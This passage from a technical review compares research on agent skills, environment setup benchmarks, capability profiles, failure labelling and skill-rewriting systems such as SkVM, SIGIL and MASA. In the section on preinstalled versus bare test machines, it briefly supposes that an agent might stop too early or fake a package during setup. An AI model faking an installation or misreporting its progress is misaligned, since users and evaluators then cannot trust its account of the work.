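Training improved the commands in the model's scripts, not their format, which the original model already got right. The improvement was not just memorization, since the average rose from 0.2 to 5.2 per run on 96 EnvBench projects kept out of the training.

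The fall on Terminal-Bench shows that the new skill was narrow. The model was trained to write a whole script without seeing any results, whereas Terminal-Bench requires it to run commands and respond to what happens. A version trained only with reinforcement learning solved nine Terminal-Bench tasks, so the imitation stage probably caused the decline. Small models can evidently learn to write better installation scripts, but this experiment provides little evidence that they can learn to diagnose errors. Even PIPer set up only about 6% of the EnvBench projects per run.

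The result also does not show whether the model had the ability before training. It may have known most of the commands and learned when to use them, or it may have gained new knowledge from Qwen3-32B's scripts.

### Is diagnosis a form of reasoning?

Diagnosing a dependency failure can take as much reasoning as the task itself, which is a reason to question Chen and colleagues' description of dependency management as non-logical. One example is SILT, a 2011 data-storage system in DeployBench whose code relies on functions that newer libraries have dropped. GPT-5.3-Codex got it working by changing eight files and adding a 52-line file that connected the old calls to modern ones. GPT-5.4-mini replaced some names and types but could not solve the deeper problem, and stopped with a report of partial success. Such repairs are ordinary programming, and a model that cannot make them may also struggle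 with the work after setup.

Once someone has diagnosed a setup problem, an agent can often reuse the fix. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with 667 fixes drawn from past runs, each recorded as a problem, an explanation and a command. One entry gives the command `apk add libgcc` for a missing file, `libgcc_s.so.1`, that stopped Rust programs from building. An agent that finds this entry only has to recognize the problem and run the command. With these fixes, EnvPilot set up 75% of 112 projects in nine programming languages.

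For DeployBench, Wang and colleagues wrote a setup script for each of the 51 tasks, including SILT, and every script worked on a fresh machine without a model. So a script can carry out even a very difficult setup once somebody has worked out what to put in it. Whether a step needs reasoning depends on how much information the agent already has.

| Part of setup | A script is enough if | Diagnosis is necessary if |
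|---|---|---|
| Finding requirements | The project's files list them | The code uses packages that no file mentions |
| Installing packages | The index has a version ready to run | Installation fails and the cause is unclear |
| Choosing versions | The package manager can find a compatible set | No set works, or the code itself is out of date |
| Setting paths | The instructions give the correct locations | Several copies exist and the wrong one runs |
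| Checking the result | The task comes with a suitable test | The agent has to decide what would prove that the setup works |

For an agent that edits spreadsheets, failures in the middle column are good candidates for an easy fix. Failures in the right-hand column may still be outside the purpose of the task, but fixing them supplies reasoning that the model did not do. SkVM's binding script may also supply some of this reasoning, because SkVM uses a language model to prepare a skill and examines the machine in advance. The Qwen models' recovery shows that they could do the rest of the task, but it does not show that they could have diagnosed the missing library.

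### Preinstalled and bare test machines

Most tests of coding agents supply a working environment, so they don't test whether the agent can set one up. *EnvAgent* (2026) notes that most code agents depend on having one. Other tests leave part of the setup to the agent. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) provides graphics drivers but none of the project's own packages, and DeployBench supplies almost nothing. EnvBench supplies several versions of Python, the usual package managers and the Android development kit, which every method had struggled to install in early trials.

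A test with everything preinstalled measures how well a model does the task once its tools work. It leaves out whether the model could have got them working, how many tokens that would have taken, and whether it would have stopped too early or faked a package. A test on a bare machine includes all of this, but a failure there does not show whether the model could have done the task with working tools.

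Running the same tasks on a prepared machine and a bare one separates setup failures from other failures. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks on the prepared machine and 40 on the bare one. Setup then accounts for the 30-point difference, while the 30 failures that remain on the prepared machine have some other cause. A company that runs all its agents on one standard machine can rely on the higher score, but someone who wants to know how a model would perform on an unfamiliar machine needs the lower one.

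EnvBench and DeployBench do not test models in a prepared environment, so they provide only half of this comparison. Chen and colleagues made the full comparison, but only for their two tasks. They write that their earlier experiments used machines with everything installed. Those experiments appear to include their main comparison of original and rewritten skills. If so, the rewritten skills cannot have helped weaker models by supplying missing packages, even though Chen and colleagues cite the weaker models' gains as evidence that these models have trouble managing dependencies.

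## How capability profiles are built

An agent's total score does not show which part of a task went wrong. To find out, researchers test basic operations one at a time, label the errors in failed runs, or give the model more and more of the solution until it succeeds. Testing single operations produces a *capability profile*, a record of how well a model performs each operation in a given harness.

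### SkVM's catalogue of operations

In SkVM, Chen and colleagues use capability profiles to compare what a skill requires with what a model can do. They first used a language model to help break 50 varied skills down into 19 basic operations. They then checked whether those 19 covered the requirements of all 15,063 skills in their collection, and added any missing operation that at least 1% of the skills needed. The final catalogue has 26 operations in four categories and covers the requirements of 95% of the skills.

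Each operation must be general enough to appear in many skills, and it must concern whether the output has the correct structure, not whether it is insightful or well argued. Skills need the same operation to different depths, so Chen and colleagues divide each operation into levels.

| Operation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) | Basic commands | Pipes, redirection and loops | Complex pipelines |
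| Arithmetic | One step | Several steps | Compound calculations |
| Running programs | A single command | Parameters and relative paths | A chain of several steps |
| Following a procedure | 3 steps in order | 5 to 7 steps with branches | Loops and verification |

SkVM has a set of short tests for each level, and a model that passes them has at least that level. A model that can manage level 3 should also manage levels 1 and 2. Chen and colleagues checked this by running the tests on different models. When a model passed a higher level but failed a lower one, they concluded that the levels were badly defined, revised them and tested again.

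This check assumes that all models find the same things hard, but they don't always. In Kate and colleagues' tests, for example, writing code helped most models but hurt the smallest. A model can also fail an easy test by chance, and a researcher might then revise levels that were fine.

### One row of a profile

Suppose a spreadsheet skill requires the agent to run `python scripts/average.py --file ../data/orders.xlsx`. The skill needs level 2 in running programs because the command includes a parameter, `--file`, followed by a relative path, which gives the file's location starting from the agent's current folder.

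A small model correctly runs `python average.py` when the script is in its current folder. It starts the longer command from the wrong folder, however, and gets an error because the file does not exist there. It passes the level 1 tests and fails those for level 2, so its row looks like this:

| Operation | Level the skill needs | Level the model has | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running programs | 2 | 1 | 1 |

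The row alone does not explain the failure, because level 2 covers both parameters and paths. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a skill for making slides needed five operations. The model had the required level in four, but only level 1 in running programs, where the skill needed level 2. The failed tests showed that the model could not work out relative paths, so SkVM put full paths in the skill.

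A gap of the same size in another row can reflect a different problem. Averaging the March orders takes an addition and a division, so it needs level 2 in arithmetic. A model with only level 1 would also have a gap of 1, but its problem would be reasoning. Because the catalogue mixes logical and non-logical operations, a large total gap does not show that a model only has trouble with formats and files.

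A profile can also miss reasoning errors, because the catalogue doesn't cover whether the content makes sense. A model could pass every test in the table above and still count the total row as an order.

### What a profile costs and what it describes

A full profile took 7.3 minutes and $0.033 for Devstral-small, and 31.1 minutes and $0.079 for Qwen3-30B. Chen and colleagues give about 20 minutes as typical in the software's documentation. SkVM needs only one profile for each combination of model and harness and reuses it for every skill.

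If all 26 operations have three levels, a profile covers 78 levels. Devstral-small's profile cost about 0.04 cents per level, which implies that the tests are short, and short tests can give the wrong result by chance. If 5% of the results were wrong, the profile would contain about four errors. Repeating the tests would reduce such errors, and ten full profiles of Devstral-small would cost only 33 cents.

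The profile describes the model and harness together. Chen and colleagues found that changing the harness altered scores about as much as changing the model. With the original skills, the same model's average score differed by up to 13 points between OpenCode and OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness.

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that most existing evidence on skills cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Some researchers test each model in its own developer's harness, so a difference in scores may come from either. Others test many models in one harness, which may suit some models better than others. Profiling one model in several harnesses would show which gaps persist across them. A gap in running programs, for instance, might disappear in a harness that handles paths differently.

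Some gaps appear only when an agent does a real task. SkVM therefore also keeps records of failed runs.

### Labelling failed runs

Yang and colleagues started from whole tasks, running seven models on 607 of them with and without a human-written skill. The tasks were 87 science and engineering problems, 186 document jobs and 334 requests from software developers. On average across the tasks, the skills gave every model a small gain, with no clear difference between weak and strong models.

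Yang and colleagues then selected the tasks on which skills helped stronger models more than weaker ones. They defined the gain as the score with the skill minus the score without it, averaged over the models in a group. A task-skill pair qualified if the frontier models gained at least 10 points, and at least 10 points more than the weak models. If the frontier models already scored 95% or more without the skill, the moderate models could meet this condition instead. The researchers dropped any task on which the weak models scored at least 80% with the skill, because there was little left to improve. After this selection, 103 task-skill pairs remained, 17% of the total.

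On these pairs, skills raised the frontier models' scores by 29.2 points on average and the weak models' by 1.2. GPT-5.6-luna gained 31.1 points, while Gemma-4-E4B lost 8.8. The selection rule guarantees such a difference, even when it is partly due to chance. If the skills were useless and every model had a 50% chance of passing any task, about a third of the pairs would still qualify with one run per condition. Real results are much less random, because models nearly always pass some tasks and nearly always fail others, but some of the 103 pairs probably qualified by chance. The pairs are useful for studying how weak models fail, but they don't show how often skills fail to help weak models in general.

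For each pair, Yang and colleagues read the three weak models' runs with the skill and labelled the first failure they could observe.

| Label | What happened in the run | Pairs with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | The agent produced nothing, for example because it stopped after one or two calls or left an error unresolved | 51 |
| Instruction following | The agent produced something but missed requirements stated in the skill | 35 |
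| Context management | The agent worked on the skill's examples instead of the task, or saved its output to the wrong path | 28 |
| Verification | The output was complete but wrong, and the agent had not checked it effectively | 17 |

The 131 labels outnumber the pairs because different models can fail the same task in different ways. If all three models fail the same way, the pair gets the label only once, so the counts do not show how many runs each problem affected.

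None of the labels is for bad reasoning. If an agent wrongly saves 144 as the average of the March orders, its run would be labeled a verification failure, or an instruction-following failure if the skill had warned about total rows. The table therefore cannot show what share of the failures had causes other than bad reasoning.

Recording only the first failure also overrepresents problems that occur early. Suppose 40 of 100 runs stop at a tool error, and 40% of runs would use a wrong formula whether or not they hit a tool error. Then 40 runs would be labelled as tool errors but only 24 as wrong formulas, because the other 16 would have stopped before reaching the formula. This may partly explain why tool execution was the most common label and verification the least common.

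Yang and colleagues also found that 86% of failed weak-model runs broke a requirement already stated in the skill, so most of these agents had at least some of the guidance they needed. The figure does not show why they failed to follow it, since following an instruction can itself take reasoning. It also does not show that the broken requirement caused the failure. A long skill may contain so many requirements that nearly any failed run breaks one, and some successful runs may break one too.

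The figure may also reflect Gemma-4-E4B more than the other models. With the original skills, Gemma scored 2.9% on the 103 pairs, compared with 32.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and 52.9% for Qwen3.6-flash. If these scores are close to pass rates, Gemma accounts for nearly half of the failed runs.

### Wrong formats and wrong files

Software can label runs much faster than people can read them. The UK AI Security Institute used it to find refusals in thousands of transcripts. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) used fixed rules to label failures on HEAT-24, a set of 24 small tasks such as correcting a settings file or returning information as JSON. Six models tried each task once in each of three harnesses, for a total of 432 runs.

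The harnesses differed only in their instructions. The light one gave the model a role and the task. The balanced one added a four-step process and a list of files the model was allowed to change. The strict one had six stages, success criteria and instructions for checking the result. The models had no tools. Cho put all twelve files into the prompt, and the harness applied any edits the model wrote in its reply.

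| Model | Failed runs, of 72 | Wrong format | Wrong file | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57 | 19 | 37 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62 | 15 | 41 | 6 |

Wrong formats caused 31 of the first three models' 35 failures. The three small models broke the format slightly more often, 36 times, but they also made many other errors. Their most common error was changing a file outside the permitted set.

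The results are weak evidence about strong and weak models in general. Cho sorted the models into four tiers, and each of the top three contained only one model. The lowest tier contained three, but two of them made 78 of the tier's 80 wrong-file errors, while the third, Gemma, did about as well as GPT-OSS-120B. The small models were also limited to 4,096 tokens, which may have hurt them on tasks with long files.

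Cho concludes that the capable models understood the tasks, because none of Gemini's or Qwen3.5-122B's failures in the two longer harnesses was labelled a wrong answer. The labels cannot establish this, because the software checks an answer only if it can parse the reply. It therefore labels a reply with both a wrong format and a wrong value only as a wrong format.

Comparing harnesses gives better evidence. Gemini passed 23 of the 24 tasks in the light harness, including all those that mainly tested JSON output, but only 14 in the balanced one and 16 in the strict one. It could clearly do most of the tasks it failed when the instructions were longer. Qwen3.5-2B passed none in the light harness, 14 in the balanced one and one in the strict one. Many of its wrong-file errors were therefore avoidable, although the balanced harness also listed the permitted files, which the light one did not.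 Llama passed no more than five tasks in any harness.

HEAT-24 and the study by Yang and colleagues differ on the most common failure of weaker models, partly because they label failures differently. HEAT-24 could not include tool-execution failures because its models had no tools to call. An output saved in the wrong place could count as a wrong file in HEAT-24, but Yang and colleagues would label it a context management failure.

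### Drawing the categories from the results

Researchers can also derive the categories from models' failures. In *SKILLVERSE* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares two models' replies to a request and writes a critique, using programs to check details such as word counts. The system splits each critique into individual judgements, for example that a model failed to identify cities in Eastern Europe. It then groups similar judgements into a tree of skills, from broad ones such as coding to narrow ones such as writing database queries. A model's success rate at a skill is the share of judgements in that group that are favourable.

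Tian and colleagues compared larger and smaller models in three families from 2024. The larger models did better at more than 95% of the skills, but the exceptions included producing JSON, formatting text and keeping to a word count. Together with Gemini's results on HEAT-24, this suggests that format errors are not limited to weaker models. But the success rates depend partly on the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o both judged 1,000 pairs of replies, and their judgements had a correlation of 0.65, so a different judge could change many individual results.

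They also tested whether such a profile could predict new failures. GPT-4o read the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, and proposed tasks that Gemini would probably do badly. Gemini succeeded 55% of the time on these tasks, compared with 77% on tasks that GPT-4o had proposed without seeing the results. For example, GPT-4o correctly predicted that Gemini would struggle with logical rules about which words to use or avoid, where it succeeded only 15% of the time.

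This tests a profile more directly than Chen and colleagues' evaluation of SkVM, which mainly measured how much skills improved after rewriting. A rewritten skill could help a model even if parts of the model's profile were wrong.

### Adding help step by step

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) shows how added help can locate a failure, using the example of a model that fails a problem about how much Janet earns each day from selling eggs. The model has to add up the eggs she uses, subtract them from the total and multiply the remainder by the price. It still fails when told how many eggs she uses, but gives the correct answer, $18, when told how many she has left to sell.

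An and colleagues use GPT-OSS-120B to split each question into steps and answer each step. They then create versions of the question that supply the first answer, the first two, and so on, up to all but the last. They keep a question only if GPT-OSS-120B solves every version, because a mistake in a supplied answer would probably mislead the model.

The *minimum scaffolding level*, *k*, is the smallest number of supplied answers the model needs to succeed. It is 0 if the model needs no help, 2 in the egg example, and −1 if the model fails even with all the available help. An and colleagues interpret the egg example as a failure to combine subtraction with multiplication. The model might instead be unable to subtract at all, so they also test each step separately.

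The method was applied to six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using school maths, competition maths and questions about dates and times. Models with the same overall score could have different weaknesses. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite 3.3 8B each answered about 32% of the date and time questions correctly. But on 65 questions about overlapping times and meeting slots, Qwen failed 23% even with full help, while Granite failed 8%.

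An and colleagues conclude that testing skills separately overestimates models, because skills that look sound alone often fail in combination. Their data give mixed support for this. The table shows results for 61 time questions, each with five steps: a unit conversion, two calculations with durations, another conversion and JSON output.

| Model | Unit conversion alone (%) | Duration arithmetic alone (%) | JSON alone (%) | Whole question, no help (%) | Whole question, only with help (%) | Never solved (%) |
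|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51 | 54 | 55 | 46 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70 | 71 | 70 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33 | 42 | 38 | 10 | 31 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 50 | 42 | 13 | 59 | 28 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 37 | 55 | 53 | 10 | 59 | 31 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 60 | 69 | 66 | 21 | 79 | 0 |

If the steps succeeded or failed independently, the chance of getting all five right would be the product of their success rates. For Qwen2.5-7B, this is 0.70² × 0.71² × 0.70, or about 17%, but the model solved 67% of the questions. All six models did better than the product of their success rates. Each rate is an average over every question that uses that skill, so one explanation is that these 61 questions were relatively easy.

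Some steps may also be harder to understand when taken out of their question, so a low score on a single test can reflect a poor test. In the school maths set, the models scored only 11% to 29% when asked separately to extract quantities from a text, but they solved 78% to 94% of the whole problems, which generally require this step.

High scores on individual tests do not guarantee success on the whole task. Small error rates compound over several steps, such as an agent's tool calls, and one step can interfere with another. For example, requiring a specific output format can interfere with reasoning.

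An and colleagues also replaced the supplied answers with uninformative text, and accuracy in three models fell from 100% to about 12%. The models evidently benefited from the answers themselves, not just the new wording. Unlike the repair-only test, supplying answers gives the model part of the solution, so success shows only that the model can finish the question from that point.

An and colleagues call a question "intractable" if a model never solves it. In the 61 time questions, the last step is to output the result as JSON, and the method never supplies that step. With full help, Llama 3.2 3B had little left to do except format the result, but it still failed on 59% of the questions. An and colleagues acknowledge that trouble with the last step could explain some of these failures, so part of what looks like a deep limit on the model's ability may be a problem with output format.

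### The March orders under each method

An and colleagues have not yet applied step-by-step help to agents with tools, but the March orders example shows what might happen if they did. The table compares the three methods on the three failed runs described earlier. The last method first gives the agent the values of the four orders, then also their sum, and finally their average.

| What went wrong | Tests of single operations | Label for the first failure | Step-by-step help |
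|---|---|---|---|
| The agent counted the total row and saved 144 | May show no gap | Verification, or instruction following if the skill warned about total rows | Probably succeeds once it has the four values |
| The agent saved 90 in a sentence instead of JSON | Show a gap if a test requires similar output | Instruction following, if the skill stated the format | May fail even when given 90 |
| The script stopped at a missing package | Show no gap if the test machine has the package | Tool execution | May succeed once it has the four values |

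Step-by-step help could produce the same result in the first and third runs, although the first failed because of bad reasoning and the third because of a missing package. An agent that already has the four values doesn't need to open the workbook, so it doesn't need the package. The tool-execution label is correct for the third run, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have included the total row with the package installed.

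## Rewriting a skill from a capability profile

A developer can use a capability profile to adapt a skill before the target model starts a task, without changing the model's weights. In SkVM, a language model rewrites the skill when the user installs it. It breaks the skill into concrete tasks, lists the operations they require and the level of each, and compares them with the profile. Where the skill requires more than the target model can do, the rewriting model changes the instructions. SkVM stores the new version for that combination of target model and harness. Chen and colleagues call this *compiling* a skill, after compilers, which translate one program for different processors.

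### Compensation and substitution

*Compensation* keeps the skill's method but makes it easier to follow. It suits a model that can perform the required operation, but only at a lower level than the skill needs. The rewriting model identifies what the higher level demands beyond the lower one and removes that demand, for instance by adding an example, making an instruction more explicit or tightening a constraint.

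*Substitution* reaches the same goal by another method. SkVM uses it when the model lacks the operation entirely or the gap is too wide for compensation. For example, a skill might analyse tables with pandas and need level 3 in writing Python, when the model has only level 1. If the model has level 2 in SQL, a database query language, SkVM can rewrite the skill to use SQL queries instead. It looks for such alternatives while listing the skill's requirements. Chen and colleagues prefer compensation where possible because it preserves the skill author's intent.

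The slide-making skill from the previous section used python-pptx, a Python package, and relative paths that the model could not work out. SkVM found that switching to PptxGenJS, a JavaScript library, would lower the required level of ability in running programs to one the model had. Because the gap was only one level, SkVM kept the Python method and made the paths absolute. In the March orders skill, the same change would turn `../data/orders.xlsx` into something like `/home/agent/data/orders.xlsx`, which works from any folder.

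Compensation can supply reasoning as well as remove an obstacle, depending on what the rewriting model adds. Correcting a path only removes an obstacle, because it gives the model no information about slides or averages. But an added example that averages a few orders and skips the total row would solve most of the March task.

### Skills that make weaker models worse

Devstral-small treated PptxGenJS, the library that SkVM did not select, as a command-line program. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with the same skill. Compensation could have added a line explaining that a script has to load PptxGenJS. Substitution could have recommended python-pptx, which Devstral-small used when it had no skill. The user could also have deleted the skill and gotten a score of 95 without any rewriting.

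Such harm was fairly common in Chen and colleagues' tests of eight models, where adding a skill lowered the score on 15% of tasks overall, 7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25% for Qwen3-30B. On another 17%, the skill made no difference even though the model had room to improve. Lan and colleagues found that weaker models did worse with the original skill than with no skill in six of eight comparisons.

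Other studies disagree about whether weaker models are especially at risk. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports that skills helped smaller models relatively more than larger ones in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, although the design of its comparison favours runs with a skill. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no reliable effect on compact, frontier or reasoning models as groups. The effects on individual models varied more, even among compact ones. One version of the skills, which included examples, raised Gemini Flash's score by 7.1 points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 5.4.

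It may be safer to test each skill on the model that will use it. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested 117 pairs of web-development skills and projects on four models. A skill's effect on one model was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another (−0.08 to 0.12). In 74% of the pairs, the skill helped at least one model and hurt at least one other. A database skill raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 33 points on one project and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22 each. Random variation between runs would also push the correlations towards zero, so the effects may differ less between models than these figures suggest.

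### How much SkVM's rewriting helped

Chen and colleagues tested SkVM on 118 tasks in three harnesses: their minimal one, OpenCode and OpenClaw. The eight models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 down to Qwen3-30B and Devstral-small. For each task, they averaged the results over five different inputs, which they scored with a mixture of code and language-model grading. They compared four conditions:

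| Condition | What the agent received |
|---|---|
| No skill | The task alone |
| Original | The skill as published |
| Skill-Creator | The skill as improved by Anthropic's Skill-Creator, running on Claude Opus 4.6 |
| SkVM | The skill as rewritten from the model's profile and then revised from failed runs |

SkVM's version had the highest average score in all 24 combinations of model and harness. It raised task completion by 15.3% on average, and weaker models gained the most. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that these models can already handle the logic. In the minimal harness, SkVM beat Skill-Creator by 25% for Qwen3-30B and by 10% for Devstral-small. It also cut the largest difference between the OpenCode and OpenClaw harnesses from 13 points to 5.

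Stronger models gained less in accuracy but often used fewer tokens, because they had fewer errors to correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 used almost 40% fewer tokens in the minimal harness. Some weaker models used more tokens because they now got further through their tasks.

The comparison with Skill-Creator is the most useful for judging the profile, because both conditions involve rewriting. It still doesn't isolate the profile's contribution, since SkVM's version also benefited from revisions based on failed runs. A better test would be to give the rewriting model another model's profile. If the skills were just as good, the profile would not be what helped.

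### The choice of baseline

A gain over the original skill can be misleading, because the model may do worse with that skill than with none. In a more detailed experiment on Qwen3-30B, Chen and colleagues sorted the skills into 14 categories and scored the model in the minimal harness without a skill, with the original skill, and after each stage of rewriting. The model scored lower with the original skill than without one in 11 categories. Rewriting from the profile then raised the average score by 88%.

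Suppose a model scores 40 without a skill and 25 with the original. An 88% improvement on 25 brings it to 47. The skill's user sees a gain of 22 points, but 15 of them only undo the harm that the skill had caused, and the model is 7 points better off than with no skill at all. These scores are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any skill that starts out harmful. A fair estimate of what rewriting adds is

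*s*(rewritten) − max[*s*(no skill), *s*(original)],

where *s* is the average score in each condition. SkVM's versions did beat both baselines on average in every combination of model and harness, so they did more than repair damage. But the 88% figure greatly overstates how much Qwen3-30B gained from having a skill.

The figures for harm are also hard to compare. Chen and colleagues report that SkVM's skills lowered scores on 4.5% of tasks, against 15% for the original skills. The 15% is measured against using no skill, but their chart of SkVM's results uses the original skill as the baseline. If the 4.5% also uses that baseline, it leaves out tasks where SkVM's version scored higher than a harmful original but still lower than no skill.

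### Later revisions and how they backfire

SkVM also uses its records of failed runs to revise skills. If a skill fails repeatedly, SkVM checks whether the cause is the particular tasks or a general mismatch between the skill and the model, and revises the skill only in the second case. The rewriting model receives the logs, along with any record of how the agent recovered by itself, and compensates for the weak points. Each revision starts from the best version so far, and SkVM restores the earlier version if the new one does worse.

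These revisions helped Qwen3-30B further, raising the number of categories with full scores from 8 of 14 after one round to 10 after three. Each round used new tasks of the same type, so the model could not simply have repeated earlier answers, but some of the change may be due to differences in difficulty between rounds.

In one revision, SkVM added an example file to the skill to help with line charts, but the file was so long that it caused parsing errors, and the score fell. SkVM needed three more rounds of revision to correct the problem. An example can make an instruction easier to understand, but it also gives the model more to read, and small models often handle long input badly. Compensation can therefore lower one demand on the model while raising another that the rewrite did not account for.

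Restoring the earlier version works only if somebody measures the decline. The released software can generate practice tasks for this purpose. According to Chen and colleagues' documentation, it uses two tasks by default to guide the revision and holds back a third to test it, and the user then accepts or rejects the result. One test task provides little evidence, because an agent that succeeds half the time would pass it half the time even if the revision had not helped. Users can also have the software revise a skill from an existing log without running the agent again, but then they have no new score for judging the revision.

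### An outside test

SkVM did much worse in a comparison by other researchers. Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (*SIGIL*, 2026) gave GPT-4o 11 legal and security compliance skills that require steps to be done in the right order. One, for example, requires the agent to check that a privacy agreement is in place before sending patient data to another company. GPT-4o met 32.6% of the requirements with the original skills and 31.7% with SkVM's versions. GEPA, which revises instructions using feedback from runs, reached 37.2%.

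The researchers' own system, SIGIL, reached 100%. It turns the skill into a program that carries out the steps in order and calls the model only for decisions that need judgement, such as whether a document contains patient data. This prevents skipped steps, which can still happen with a rewritten skill because the model has to keep track of every step.

The test suggests that SkVM's gains may not extend to long procedures in which every step counts. It doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' results, since it measured whether the agent followed the procedure, not whether it completed the task. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers used GPT-4.1 to rewrite skills for SkVM and the much newer Claude Opus 5 to write SIGIL's programs.

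SIGIL also needs no profile. Dantanarayana and colleagues ran the same programs with four models on SkillsBench, a set of tasks that come with skills. Compared with the original skills, the programs raised the average share of checks passed by 35.7 points for GPT-4o, 34.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 20.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 3.5 for GLM-5.2. *SkillSmith* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which Claude Opus 4.7 converted each skill once for use by several models. With the converted skills, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved three tasks that it had failed with the originals.

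### A general guide instead of a profile

The rewriting model might also do well with a description of how weak models tend to fail, without knowing anything about the particular model. Yang and colleagues tested this on the 103 task-skill pairs they had selected because skills helped stronger models more. In their guide, they told the rewriting model to distinguish tools from file formats, to put the task and the output location at the start, and to give each requirement an action, a target and a way to tell when it is complete. They also told it to end the skill with an independent check of the result. The rewriting model saw the task, the original skill and a list of tools, but no record of earlier runs.

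| Average score (%) | Qwen3.6-flash | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill | 52.9 | 2.9 | 32.3 |
| Rewritten by the same model | 47.6 | 5.6 | 28.0 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6-sol | 56.3 | 13.9 | 30.3 |
| Rewritten by GLM-5.3 | 62.6 | 13.8 | 37.4 |
| Rewritten by Kimi-K3 | 61.6 | 17.0 | 37.4 |

When Kimi-K3, a strong Chinese model, rewrote the skills, the three models' scores rose by 5.1 to 14.1 points. The weaker models did worse on average when they rewrote their own skills. When Yang and colleagues replaced the guide with a single sentence asking for a skill that works for all models, Kimi-K3's rewrites still helped two of the three models. The guide added another 5.1 to 6.0 points for each model, more than half of the average gain.

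The gains over the original skills are probably somewhat overestimated. Some of the 103 pairs probably qualified by chance, so the original skills would also have scored higher on a second run. The comparison between the guide and the single sentence avoids this problem.

Kimi-K3 could also see the task when it rewrote the skill. Yang and colleagues discarded any rewritten skill that gave away the answer, but a skill can supply much of the reasoning a task requires without stating the answer. SkVM rewrites skills from a profile before any task arrives, so it has less opportunity to supply that reasoning.

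### Matching the level of detail to the model

In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked how much detail a skill should contain. They wrote the same advice at three lengths for ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating food. The concise version of one skill reads, "Open microwave, put object in, heat it." The moderate version adds when to do this, and the detailed version lists six numbered commands and two common mistakes.

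| Household tasks completed (%) | No skill | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1 | 16.4 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 42.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 7.9 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 44.3 |

Qwen3-4B did best with moderate skills and Gemma3-4B with concise ones, although both have 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B did best with no skill, often taking a short, direct route to the goal. Skills led it to explore and deliberate more than it needed to.

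The columns in the Qwen rows seem to come from different sets of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. On one type of task, the success rates with no skill and with moderate skills match fractions of 13 tasks, while those with concise and detailed skills match fractions of 15 or 30. The Gemma rows do not have this problem. Detailed skills more than doubled the success rate of Gemma3-27B, but Gemma3-4B completed no tasks with them.

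Because no simple rule linked model size to the best level of detail, Yu and colleagues built MASA, a system that searches for the right wording. It starts from a *model card*, a description of the model's design, training, strengths and weaknesses. Most of the card comes from the developer's documentation, but a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adds the weaknesses after reading a few practice runs. The card is much vaguer than SkVM's profile, listing "limited reasoning depth" and possible trouble with complex planning for Qwen3-4B. Lan and colleagues call such cards coarse and note that the necessary details are largely unavailable for closed models.

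DeepSeek then rewrites the skills repeatedly, using the card and the model's failed runs. MASA scores each run as

*R* = *S* − *λN*,

where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *N* is the share of steps that changed nothing in the game, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. It improves the general advice first, keeping a new version only if the average score rises. It then explores several lines of revision for each type of task. With ten revisions per type and 100 runs to score each, this stage can take 6,000 runs for the six types of household task.

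The table compares MASA with three simpler options, including one where DeepSeek rewrites the skill once, using the card. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.

| Tasks completed (%) | No skill | Shared skill | One rewrite from the card | MASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, household | 17.1 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, household | 32.1 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 57.9 |
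| Qwen3-14B, household | 37.9 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, household | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, shopping | 23.0 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, shopping | 4.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, shopping | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, shopping | 6.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 34.6 |

The single rewrite is closest to what SkVM does before the first run. It helped only modestly on household tasks, and on shopping tasks all four models did worse with it than with no skill. Most of MASA's gain therefore came from trying out revisions, not from the card. On a third set of tasks, answering questions with a search engine, MASA beat the best alternative by about 1 point or less.

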